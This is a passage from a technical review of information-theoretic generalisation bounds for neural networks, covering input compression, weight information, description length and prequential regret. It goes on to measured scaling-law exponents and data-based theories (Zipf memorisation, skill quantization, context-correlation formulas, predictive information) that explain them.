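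They made two-label tasks from five image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and satellite images (EuroSAT). In one experiment, they drew 900 random combinations of task, depth, activation function, regularisation strength and training-set size (250 to 2,000 examples) for each collection, and checked each network at five points during training. In another, they evaluated up to 4,500 networks per collection at the end of training, with 1,000 or 2,000 examples. They discarded cases in which the upper limit on I(X;T) was too high to be reliable. The confidence level was 95%, so a valid bound should hold in at least 95% of cases.

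| Images | Bound held during training | Bound held at the end | Gap of an accurate network (points) | Bound for that network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | 100% | −0.1 | 8.1 |
| SVHN | 44.5% | 27.0% | 9.3 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 68.0% | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| EuroSAT | 93.6% | 95.0% | 0.0 | 22.6 |

For each collection, the last two columns describe the network with the smallest bound among the three that were most accurate at the end of training. These bounds are fairly tight for so few examples. The closest match was a CIFAR-10 network from the first experiment, with a gap of 5.6 points and a bound of 7.6. But the bound failed in most cases on house numbers. Underestimating I(X;T) is unlikely to be the cause, because Galloway and colleagues used its upper limit, which makes the bound easier to satisfy.

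They emphasise that the bound held much more often for accurate networks. On the SVHN house-number images, it held for 94% of those with at least 80% test accuracy at the end of training. Part of this improvement is automatic, since the gap between training and test accuracy cannot exceed 20 points for such a network. Selecting networks with perfect training accuracy avoids that problem and requires no test data. During training, the bound held for 73% of these networks on CIFAR-10 and for all of them in four other collections, including SVHN, where only 20 networks qualified.

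Galloway and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 satellite images with random labels, which make generalisation impossible. With fairly strong regularisation, the bound on the generalisation gap was 33.1 points for the true labels and 15.5 for the random ones, but the actual gaps were −0.8 and 21.3. The network trained on random labels thus had the lower bound but the larger gap, and its gap exceeded its bound. This was partly because it fitted only 71% of the random labels, and a closer fit generally needs more information about the input. When weaker regularisation let both networks fit their training data perfectly, the random labels gave the higher bound, as the theory predicts. I(X;T) was therefore informative about the gap only among networks that fitted their data equally well.

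Even among networks with perfect training accuracy, the bound was only weakly associated with the gap. Their rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) ranged from 0.19 on CIFAR-10 to 0.39 on FashionMNIST. One small result supports the role of n, the number of training examples. On a single CIFAR-10 task with three training-set sizes, I(X;T) alone ranked the gaps poorly, while the full bound, which divides by n, ranked them consistently across the three sizes. However, three sizes are too few to measure an exponent. Galloway and colleagues also caution against applying their results to ordinary networks, which the infinite-width approximation describes less well as depth, regularisation and the number of examples increase.

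### Counting what the network learned about its examples

One way to rule out the memorising encoder is to limit what the network can store about its training set. Let S be the training set and W the trained weights. I(S;W) is then the average number of bits that the weights reveal about which examples the network saw. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues call a limit on this quantity a compressed model, as opposed to a compressed input. For a loss between 0 and 1, bounds of this type have roughly the form

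gap ≤ √((I(S;W) · ln 2 + c) / (2n)),

where c collects smaller terms. The memorising encoder no longer causes a contradiction. To store 10,000 unpredictable labels, the weights must hold at least 10,000 bits about the training set, so the limit is at least 0.59 and the actual gap of 0.5 is below it.

These bounds do not involve T, so they cannot support the claim that compressed representations generalise. I(S;W) is also hard to measure because it depends on how the weights would vary across many training sets, and it can be infinite for a deterministic algorithm. A variant that is always finite pools 2n examples, trains on a random half, and measures how much information the weights contain about which half was used.

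Kawaguchi and colleagues combined the two kinds of information. They first proved a bound for an encoder fixed in advance:

gap ≤ G₃ · √((I(X;T|Y) · ln 2 + G₂) / n) + G₁/√n.

Here I(X;T|Y) is the information T holds about the input beyond what it holds about the label, so I(X;T) = I(X;T|Y) + I(T;Y). In the four-input example, I(X;T|Y) is 0 for the pairing that matches the labels and 1 bit for the useless pairing, so the new bound can distinguish them. The new bound also contains the information itself rather than 2 raised to that power, which Kawaguchi and colleagues describe as an exponential improvement.

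They then extended the bound to a learned encoder E by replacing I(X;T|Y) with the sum I(X;T|Y) + I(E;S). The proof has three steps:

1. Across random training sets, training nearly always produces one of about 2^I(E;S) encoders.
2. The bound for a fixed encoder applies to each of them separately.
3. Making it hold for all of them at once adds the logarithm of their number, which is about I(E;S).

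The bound can be calculated at whichever layer gives the lowest value. Deeper layers hold less irrelevant information about the input, but they depend on more weights, which together hold more information about the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues measured this trade-off in their networks. The memorising encoder has a small first term, but its I(E;S) is at least n bits, so the theorem correctly gives no useful guarantee.

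The improvement from exponential to linear depends on G₃, which Kawaguchi and colleagues treat as roughly constant. G₃ is the sum, over the values of T, of the loss at each value times the square root of its probability. Suppose there are two labels, each class has 2^k equally likely values of T, and the classifier gets a tenth of them wrong. Then I(X;T|Y) is k bits and G₃ is 0.2 · 2^(k/2), which is 6.4 for 10 bits and 205 for 20 bits, so the bound again grows exponentially with the information. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays small if the squared loss at each value, weighted by its probability, falls off at least exponentially from one value to the next. Equally likely values violate this condition, and are the case where the original counting argument was exact.

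Their experiments give the extra term mixed support. In a toy task with 50 training points, they trained 216 small networks while holding the estimated I(X;T) nearly constant, and kept the 180 that fitted the data well. The correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.38 for I(X;T|Y) alone. It rose to 0.41 when they added the information in the weights, rescaled to match I(X;T|Y) on average. The theorem uses the sum without rescaling, and the correlation for that sum was 0.02.

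The results were stronger for 540 larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the gap in loss was 0.71 for I(X;T|Y) at its lowest layer, 0.25 for the information in all the weights, and 0.84 for the lowest sum of the two terms. By rank correlation, the sum did no better than I(X;T) averaged over layers (0.84 against 0.85). Every network had 15,000 training images, so these correlations show which settings generalise better at that sample size, not how the gap falls with n. The exponent in the bound is 1/2 unless one of the information terms or G₃ grows with n.

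### The length of a description

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, doubt that any bound based on I(X;T) can explain generalisation. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabelling of T, so it does not reflect how simple the encoder is. They consider a classifier that outputs 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a learned threshold. Its generalisation gap is at most of order √(log n/n), whichever threshold it learns. If the two outputs are equally common, the output carries 1 bit of information about the input, as much as the output of the memorising encoder.

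They also question the result of Kawaguchi and colleagues. For learned encoders, they could not derive the simple rate √((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n) from the theorem, partly because they saw no reason for I(E;S) to stay bounded as n grows. Kawaguchi and colleagues state that rate only for a fixed encoder, so the objection is that the rate does not cover ordinary training, where the encoder is learned.

Sefidgaran and colleagues replace I(X;T) with the cost of describing the representations of n training inputs and n new inputs together. The code must be symmetric, which means that it assigns the same cost if two examples with the same label exchange their values of T. It therefore cannot exploit knowledge of which examples were used for training. For K labels, the expected gap is at most

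2 · √((2 · description length + K + 2) / n),

with the length in natural units. If T equals the true label on every input, exchanging values within a class changes nothing and the description costs nothing. For two labels and n = 10,000, the limit is then 0.04. The memorising encoder gives half of the new inputs in each class the wrong value, and the description must specify which ones. That takes about 1.6 bits per training example, so the limit stays above 1 however large n becomes.

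The symmetry requirement also loosens the limit for harmless encoders. Suppose T holds the true label plus one irrelevant bit, such as whether a photograph is brighter than average, and half of each class has each value. The code must then use about one bit for each of the 2n inputs, so the limit again stays above 1, even if the encoder is fixed and the classifier ignores the extra bit. The paper's use of lossy compression may help, because it replaces the original model with a coarser one whose generalisation gap is nearly the same. Sefidgaran and colleagues introduce this for continuous representations, whose exact description would be infinitely long, but a coarser encoder could also drop the irrelevant bit.

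The choice of code also affects training. In *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) learn the code from the data, as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and add the description length to the training objective. In their experiments this outperformed the variational information bottleneck, a popular method that penalises an estimate of I(X;T). This is evidence that description length is a better quantity to penalise than mutual information, but it does not show that short descriptions explain why networks trained without such a penalty generalise.

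### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues connect I(E;S), the extra term that accounts for memorisation in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, to the description length of the weights. The weights determine the encoder, so I(E;S) cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, which cannot exceed the average length of any code for them. I(E;S) is therefore small if the weights have a short description, but it can also be small when they don't.

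Nobody knows the shortest code for the weights of a large network, so Yang and colleagues use prequential regret. They divide the training set into blocks, train on the first block, and record the network's total loss on the second. They then train on both and record the loss on the third, and so on. The regret is the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on the whole training set. They prove that the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could infer from the inputs and weights alone. Yang and colleagues cannot check this condition directly, but they say that it fails for networks that underfit and can fail under strong memorisation.

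Their last theoretical step is to derive a limit on test error from the regret, but the resulting theorems don't rule out any value of it. Both theorems consider a pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set, and both include the information needed to specify the split. Suppose the network made no training errors and got every test example wrong. The probability that a random split puts all the errors in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits. The first theorem excludes only outcomes even less probable than this, so it allows a test error of 100%. It also allows this when there are some training errors, and the second theorem, for training with random elements, has the same problem.

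On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used the same grid of 540 network settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues. The correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. The published correlations for the sum of I(X;T|Y) and the encoder term were 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, regret's correlations with the gap across 99 networks were also at least 0.9. Three of those networks had badly underfitted and had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on a description length.

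A high correlation between regret and the generalisation gap is unsurprising, because each block is new to the network when it is scored. With the block sizes used on CIFAR-10, the last block holds about an eighth of the data and the network scored on it has trained on the rest, which is very close to an ordinary test on held-out data. If the final training loss is zero, the gap equals the final test loss. If test loss also falls as n^(−b) towards zero, the regret per example is the final test loss divided by 1 − b, or 1.11 times that loss for b = 0.1. Networks with the same exponent would then show a perfect correlation between regret and gap, whatever the cause of their learning curves.

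## Measured power laws and the statistics of the data

If I(X;T) stays fixed, the input compression bound falls as n^(−1/2). Measured learning curves usually fall more slowly, and their exponents vary widely across tasks. Several theories derive such exponents from the statistics of the data, without assuming that networks compress their inputs.

### Exponents measured since 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took random subsets of each dataset, roughly doubling the size each time. For every subset, they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on separate validation data. The last column of the table shows how many times more data it would take to halve the error if the trend continued.

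| Task and measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (loss) | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character (loss) | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| German-to-English translation (wrong tokens) | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition (wrong characters) | 0.299 | 10 times |
| ImageNet photographs (first guess wrong) | 0.309 | 9 times |
| ImageNet photographs (first five guesses wrong) | 0.488 | 4.1 times |
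| The bound with fixed I(X;T), for comparison | 0.5 | 4 times |

Better architectures and optimisers lowered the curves but hardly changed their slopes. For example, two quite different designs for predicting words had exponents within about 1% of each other. The power law did not hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

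*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that the loss of language models falls as a power law in dataset size, model size and compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as 0.095 for data and 0.076 for the number of parameters. Doubling the data therefore lowers the loss by about 6%, compared with 29% for an exponent of 1/2.

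In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues revised the advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data. They fitted a law similar to that of Kaplan and colleagues but with different coefficients, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out. Their data exponent was about 0.28, but it describes the loss above a floor, whereas Kaplan's formula has no floor.

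This difference can change the exponent a lot. If the loss is a floor plus a term that falls as n^(−b), the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is b times the share of the loss above the floor. With b = 0.28 and a third of the loss above the floor, the slope is 0.09, and the curve gets flatter as n grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local description of measurements rather than a universal theorem.

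In measurements published in 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues found exponents between about 0.13 and 0.19, also well below 1/2, for transformers trained on children's stories or Wikipedia articles. Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* reports that earlier theories often predicted an exponent of 1 or 1/2, but that measured exponents are usually smaller than 1/2.

### Test loss can fall without a gap

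A slope below 1/2 does not by itself contradict the bound, because the bound limits the gap between training and test error, while scaling laws describe the test loss. This gap and the test loss are especially different for large language models. As *Learning Curve Theory* notes, networks such as GPT-3 mostly process each item of training data at most once. Each batch of text is then new to the model when developers record the loss on it. On average this training loss equals the test loss at that moment, so the two curves fall together.

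The gap in the bound is the difference between the final model's loss on new text and its loss on text it has already trained on. This gap can be positive even after a single pass, because the model may have memorised some passages, but one pass allows little memorisation. Suppose that more data lowers the test loss from 3.00 to 2.80 bits per token, and the loss on the training text from 2.95 to 2.77. The gap shrinks by 0.02 bits and the test loss by 0.20, so even an exact theory of the gap would explain only a tenth of the improvement.

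The bound also depends on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent examples and a loss that cannot exceed some maximum. Cross-entropy loss has no maximum, and neighbouring words in a document are not independent.

The comparison is fairer for the networks of Hestness and colleagues, who removed regularisation such as weight decay and looked for models large enough to overfit each subset. Much of the test error may therefore have been a generalisation gap. If the gap made up nearly all of the error, the bound would require I(X;T) to grow by at least 1.3 bits per tenfold increase in data for the ImageNet top-1 exponent of 0.309, but by only 0.08 bits for the top-5 exponent of 0.488. Growth of 1.3 bits would be compatible with both exponents, but it could not explain why they differ, because a network has the same I(X;T) whether one scores its first guess or its first five.

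### A learner that only memorises

Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* asks what is the simplest learner that can produce a power law with an exponent below 1/2. Its answer is a learner that stores every training example and does nothing else. The expected error follows in four steps:

1. Input i occurs with probability p_i and always has the same label.
2. The learner repeats the stored label if it has seen the input before. Otherwise it makes an error.
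3. The probability that none of the n training examples is input i is (1 − p_i)^n, and the probability that the next input is i is p_i.
4. Multiplying these two probabilities and adding up over all inputs gives the expected error, Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n.

Every term falls exponentially with n, quickly for common inputs and slowly for rare ones. The shape of the sum depends on how many inputs have each frequency. If there are M equally likely inputs, the error is (1 − 1/M)^n, or roughly e^(−n/M), which decays faster than any power law.

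Many kinds of data instead follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency p_i of the i-th most common input is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some positive α. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the inputs with p_i well above 1/n and probably hasn't seen those with p_i well below it. The boundary lies at a rank proportional to n^(1/(1+α)). The total probability of inputs beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−α), so the error is proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent is 1/2 for α = 1 and 0.091 for α = 0.1, which is close to the 0.095 of Kaplan and colleagues. A suitable α gives any exponent between 0 and 1.

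Most other distributions with infinitely many inputs give less useful results. For instance, if p_i falls exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. Models with a fixed number of parameters typically have exponents of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss. Hutter therefore conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model can capture completely.

He also tried the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the text contained only finitely many different words. Word frequencies have α close to 0, where the formula α/(1+α) no longer makes sense, so the experiment did not test the formula.

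The learner is far simpler than a neural network and cannot generalise to unseen inputs. But it shows that a power law with a small exponent can arise without compression, because its representation T is the input itself and so I(X;T) equals H(X).

### Two sources with equal entropy

Hutter's formula also shows that entropy does not determine the learning curve. A source with 25 equally likely inputs and a source with infinitely many inputs that follow a Zipf distribution with α = 0.5 both have an entropy of 4.64 bits, but the formula gives them different learning curves.

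| Training examples | Error with 25 equally likely inputs | Error with Zipf inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% | 20% |
| 1,000 | less than 10^(−15) | 9.4% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.94% |

The first curve is exponential, and the second is a power law with exponent 1/3. The learner keeps the whole input in both cases, so I(X;T) is 4.64 bits and the input compression bound is the same.

With Zipf inputs, an encoder that keeps a fixed number of bits violates the bound at every sufficiently large n, whereas in the earlier example with one common input and 2^92 rare ones, the bound failed only over a finite range of n. Suppose there are two labels and the learner guesses when it meets a new input, so that it is wrong half the time on new inputs and never wrong on its training data. At a million examples, the gap between test and training error is 0.47 percentage points, but the bound,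 at 95% confidence, limits it to 0.37. The gap first exceeds the bound at about 250,000 examples and stays above it, because the gap falls as n^(−1/3) and the bound falls faster, as n^(−1/2).

### Skills of unequal frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar mathematics to skills instead of inputs. They suppose that a network learns separate skills or facts, such as how to continue a numbered list, and that the k-th most useful one matters for a share of the data proportional to k^(−(1+α)). If learning a skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, the loss above its floor falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), as in Hutter's model. Unlike Hutter's learner, the network can use a skill on inputs it has never seen. If each skill also uses a fixed number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α.

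In an artificial task made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, networks learned the common subtasks first, and the average loss fell smoothly even though progress on each subtask was abrupt. The exponents did not match the theory exactly. With α = 0.4, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.29 for the number of training steps, but the measured exponent was 0.45.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. That exponent implies skill frequencies proportional to k^(−1.083). They then grouped 10,000 tokens according to which changes to the weights would improve each prediction, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell roughly as k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. The theory also implies an exponent of 0.077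 for Pythia's loss during training, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06.

The predicted relation between the two exponents does not fit Kaplan and colleagues' results well either. Their exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies an exponent of 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and concluded that the results were too messy to support or contradict their model. They think their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns comes in discrete units.

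### Dimension and kernel spectra

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) relates the exponent to the dimension of the data. Natural images may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and so lie near a surface of much lower dimension d. As the number of training examples n grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest training input shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the network interpolates almost linearly between training points, its error scales as the square of this distance, and its squared loss as the fourth power. The loss then falls as n^(−4/d), so an exponent of 0.1 corresponds to 40 dimensions.

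The same power law arises from kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are. Very wide networks can behave like kernel methods. A kernel can be broken down into patterns whose weights form its spectrum, and a model trained on few examples learns mainly the patterns with large weights. If the i-th weight is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as n^(−α). For smooth kernels, α is typically proportional to 1/d.

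The predicted exponent of 4/d closely matched experiments in which one network learned to imitate another and the experimenters chose the dimension d. On standard image datasets, the relation between exponent and dimension was less clear. The theory also predicts an exponent of 1 when there are far more examples than parameters, and Bahri and colleagues confirmed this with small networks on several datasets.

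Bahri and colleagues also merged the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 photographs into fewer, broader ones. This changed the error but had no visible effect on the exponent, whereas adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs did change the exponent. With broader classes, an ideal bottleneck representation could discard more of the image, because less of it would be relevant to the label. Either the networks did not discard more, or doing so affected only the constant in front of the power law. Bahri and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly learned the structure of the images and relatively little that was specific to the classification task.

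### Hierarchies in artificial languages

Memorisation and fixed kernels both leave out much of what deep networks do. Remembering long passages of text would be of little use because they almost never recur exactly, and kernel methods do not learn new features of the data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) therefore studies artificial languages with a hidden hierarchy. Each symbol expands into several symbols at the level below, according to one of a fixed set of rules, until the lowest level produces the visible text. The frequencies of the rules at one level follow a Zipf distribution.

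When a network had to work out the top symbol from the text, its error eventually fell as n^(−α/(1+α)), the same rate as in Hutter's model. The hierarchy affected only how much data the network needed before the power law began. When a network had to predict the last token of the text, however, the exponent depended on the hierarchy and not on the rule frequencies. One set of experiments used a language with 32 symbols at each level and 8 rules per symbol, where each rule produced a pair of symbols. The theory gives an exponent of 1/3 for this language, and the measured curves agreed with it whether all rules were equally common or a single rule had all the probability.

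The exponent therefore depends on both what the network has to predict and the input distribution. In next-token prediction, error declines slowly because a network needs more data to detect correlations between tokens that are further apart. This explanation also applies to natural text.

### Predicting exponents from natural text

Cagnetta and colleagues developed it in their 2026 paper into a formula for the exponents of real language models. It uses two measurable properties of a text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as one looks at more of the preceding text. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The derivation runs as follows:

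1. Let H_k be the average uncertainty about the next token for someone who knows the k tokens before it. H_k falls towards a floor, H_∞, and the excess H_k − H_∞ is proportional to k^(−γ).
2. Some pairs of tokens occur k positions apart more often than chance would predict. The strength of the strongest such pattern is proportional to k^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the β of the bottleneck objective.)
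3. A text of n tokens gives these frequencies with a random error of order n^(−1/2). A network can detect the pattern only if k^(−β) is larger than this error, so the longest usable context is proportional to n^(1/(2β)).
4. If the network quickly learns to make good use of the context within this range, most of its remaining loss comes from the text beyond it. The loss above the floor is then proportional to H_k − H_∞ at the longest usable context.
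5. Substituting the length from step 3 into the power law from step 1 gives a loss above the floor proportional to n^(−γ/(2β)).

The exponent 1/2 from the older bounds reappears in step 3, where it describes the error in a measured correlation. Combined with the two properties of the text, it gives a different exponent for the loss, which equals 1/2 only if γ = β. H_k is also an entropy, but it concerns the information that context gives about the next token, not the information a layer keeps about its input. In this theory, more data helps because it lets the network use more of its input.

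Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They counted pairs of tokens to obtain β. There are too many possible contexts to obtain H_k by counting, so they trained transformers and measured how the loss depended on the number of preceding tokens. Different architectures gave consistent values of γ. They then trained separate models on datasets of different sizes and checked that larger models would not have achieved a lower loss, so that only the amount of data limited performance.

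| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (decline in uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (decline in correlation) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, smallest 5 datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, smallest 8 datasets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, smallest 12 datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

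The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals, while the predictions show one standard error. The predictions agree well with the measurements, especially since nobody adjusted the formula to fit the learning curves. With the TinyStories values, ten times more data lets a model use about 3.7 times more context and reduces the loss above the floor by 35%.

In a second test, Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss for each context length separately. These curves differ widely, but the theory predicts that dividing n by k^(2β) and multiplying the loss by k^γ will make them coincide. On both datasets, they did to a good approximation. The researchers also confirmed, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, that models learned to use the context within their range faster than the range expanded, as step 4 requires.

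The measured exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger TinyStories datasets, and with 12 datasets most of its confidence interval lies below the predicted range. The theory does predict that the power law will break down once the usable context approaches the maximum length a model accepts. For one architecture, modelled on Meta's LLaMA, the curves coincided best with β at about 0.65 instead of 0.88. That value would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the learning curve of the same models was compatible with 0.185.

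The WikiText prediction is also less precise than it may seem. WikiText's correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the estimate of γ comes from only the first three context lengths. The formula describes only the loss above H_∞, but the fits for γ and for the learning curves use the whole loss. As with Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a substantial floor would make both slopes shallower than the true exponents. The two slopes might still agree, since the floor would affect them similarly.

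### Limits of the data-based theories

The formula replaces one unexplained exponent with two others. Cagnetta and colleagues measure γ and β but do not derive them, although they suggest that the hierarchical structure of language may explain them. Measuring γ also requires a network already trained on a large dataset, so the formula is less useful for planning the first large training run on a new kind of text.

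Their experiments cover contexts of a few tens of tokens. Leading models accept more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions, and it is unknown whether the same mechanism limits them. The theory should not apply to shallow networks or kernel methods, which learn too slowly within the usable context. It also does not cover the speech and image exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured.

It is also unclear whether power laws in learning curves always come from power laws in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), who found power-law learning curves for random walks on graphs, even though the data had no explicit power-law structure.

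All of these theories focus on the exponent and explain much less about the constant in front of it, which better architectures improved in the experiments of Hestness and colleagues. Compression could still affect that constant, but none of these studies measured I(X;T), so they do not show whether the networks compressed their inputs.

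## Information-theoretic derivations that do produce power laws

Fourteen years before he applied the bottleneck to deep networks, Tishby co-wrote a theory in which power-law learning curves follow from information theory. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) measures how much a long series of past observations reveals about future ones. This quantity, the predictive information, is a property of the data source and is defined without reference to a network or a representation T. Later derivations also link information to loss, but make different assumptions about the source and the learner.

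### Predictive information

Let S(n) be the entropy of n successive observations. It grows roughly in proportion to n, because every observation brings some uncertainty that no amount of experience removes. One can therefore write S(n) = S₀n + S₁(n), where S₀ is the long-run entropy per observation and S₁(n) grows more slowly than n. The learning curve follows in five steps:

1. The mutual information between n past observations and n′ future ones is S(n) + S(n′) − S(n + n′).
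2. The terms in S₀ cancel, so only the terms in S₁ contribute.
3. As n′ goes to infinity, S₁(n′) − S₁(n + n′) goes to zero. The predictive information is therefore I_pred(n) = S₁(n).
4. An ideal learner who has seen n observations needs S(n + 1) − S(n) bits on average to encode the next one. With unlimited experience, it would need S₀ bits.
5. The difference is S₁(n + 1) − S₁(n), which is approximately the derivative of I_pred(n).

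This difference is the test loss above its floor. Unlike the input compression bound, the relation is an equality and concerns the test loss itself. It holds only for a learner that knows which sources are possible and how probable each one is, and that makes the best use of its data, so a real network may do worse.

Bialek and colleagues simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, to illustrate three ways predictive information can vary with sequence length. When only neighbouring spins interacted, with a fixed strength, the information stayed constant because only the last spin helped to predict the next. When the strength changed every 400,000 spins, each stretch had one number to learn, the new strength, and the information grew logarithmically. When distant spins also interacted, longer sequences revealed ever weaker interactions, and the information grew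 as a power of the length.

### Ten coefficients and a smooth curve

When a learner estimates K coefficients in a linear regression with Gaussian noise, the width of the plausible range for each coefficient after n examples is proportional to n^(−1/2). Narrowing a range by a factor of √n takes ½ log₂ n bits, so the predictive information is (K/2) log₂ n plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to n gives an excess loss of K/(2n) in natural units (nats). With 10 coefficients and 1,000 examples, the leading term is about 50 bits, the excess loss is 0.005 nats, and the squared prediction error is 1% above the noise. Ten times as much data adds only 17 bits and divides the excess loss by ten.

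The exponent is 1 for any number of parameters K. A larger K only raises the curve, so a slower power law requires a source that no fixed number of parameters can describe.

Bialek and colleagues worked out one such case, learning a smooth probability distribution over a range of length L. A second length, l, sets how smooth the distribution tends to be. More data justifies finer detail, and the best estimate from n samples behaves roughly like a histogram with √(nL/l) bins. The predictive information is about 0.72·√(nL/l) bits, and differentiating it with respect to n gives an excess loss of ¼·√(L/(nl)) nats. If L is 100 times l, the predictive information is about 7.2√n bits and the excess loss is about 2.5/√n nats.

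| Examples | Effective bins | Predictive information | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 720 bits | 0.025 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 7,200 bits | 0.0025 nats |

The exponent here is 1/2, which matches the input compression bound with fixed I(X;T) only by coincidence. This exponent comes from the smoothness of the distribution, and other sources have other exponents.

In general, the exponent depends on how rare good models are. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true source and a candidate model, and suppose the prior probability density of candidates at small D behaves like exp(−B/D^μ), where B and μ are positive. A model at divergence D then incurs a penalty of B/D^μ for its rarity under the prior and nD for its excess loss over n examples. The sum is smallest when D is proportional to n^(−1/(μ+1)), and both terms then grow as n^(μ/(μ+1)). With ν =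 μ/(μ+1), the predictive information grows as n^ν and the excess loss per example falls as n^(ν−1).

The smooth distribution has μ = 1. A measured exponent of 0.1 would require μ = 9 and ν = 0.9. Each exponent between 0 and 1 can be fitted with some value of μ, but for a well-specified class of sources one can calculate μ before seeing a learning curve. Bialek and colleagues expected from rougher arguments that ν would rise with the number of dimensions and fall with smoothness, which agrees with the dimension-based theory of Bahri and colleagues.

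A model with a finite number of parameters can also be too large for the K/(2n) law to matter in practice. Bialek and colleagues estimated that a patch of visual cortex has about 5 billion synapses, but that a person sees at most about a billion examples during the ten years it takes to master object recognition. They argued that with so few examples per parameter, it may be better to treat the learner as having infinitely many parameters.

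### The role of compression, and the case of text

The 2001 paper does discuss the bottleneck method, which, with X as the past and Y as the future, looks for a summary of the past that keeps only the predictive information. In the regression example, a few averages of the data are a sufficient statistic, so they lose no predictive information. But the learning curve comes from the entropy of the source, so a learner that stores every past example and uses them all optimally has the same curve as one that keeps only the averages. Such a summary also compresses the whole training set, whereas Tishby's later theory concerns a layer's representation of each input.

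Written English may also have power-law predictive information. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text after seeing the preceding ones. Bialek and colleagues cite Wolfgang Hilberg, who reanalysed Shannon's data in 1990 and found a component of S₁ that grew as the square root of the number of letters. The gap between the uncertainty about the next letter and its floor would then shrink as the context length to the power −1/2.

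These readers already knew English, so the number of letters measures context rather than training data. Cagnetta and colleagues later measured the same kind of decline in tokens, but they obtained a learning curve only by combining it with a second property of the text. The predictive information of a text therefore does not by itself determine how fast a language model improves with more training data.

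### Learning from an infinitely wide network

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, prove an upper bound for data from a two-layer network of infinite width. Each input is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the network's output determines the probability that a binary label is 1. The weights follow a Dirichlet process, which gives a few hidden units large weights and infinitely many others tiny ones. The parameter κ is roughly the number of units that carry significant weight.

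Their 2022 paper, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, explains that the source had to be infinitely complex, because otherwise larger models would eventually stop improving. The source also had to allow good predictions from a finite model, as real text does.

The learner is a network with m hidden units. Its excess loss, averaged over the first n predictions, is at most the sum of two terms:

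1. The estimation error is the information that the m-unit approximation holds about the true network, divided by n.
2. The misspecification error is the loss that remains because m units cannot reproduce infinitely many.

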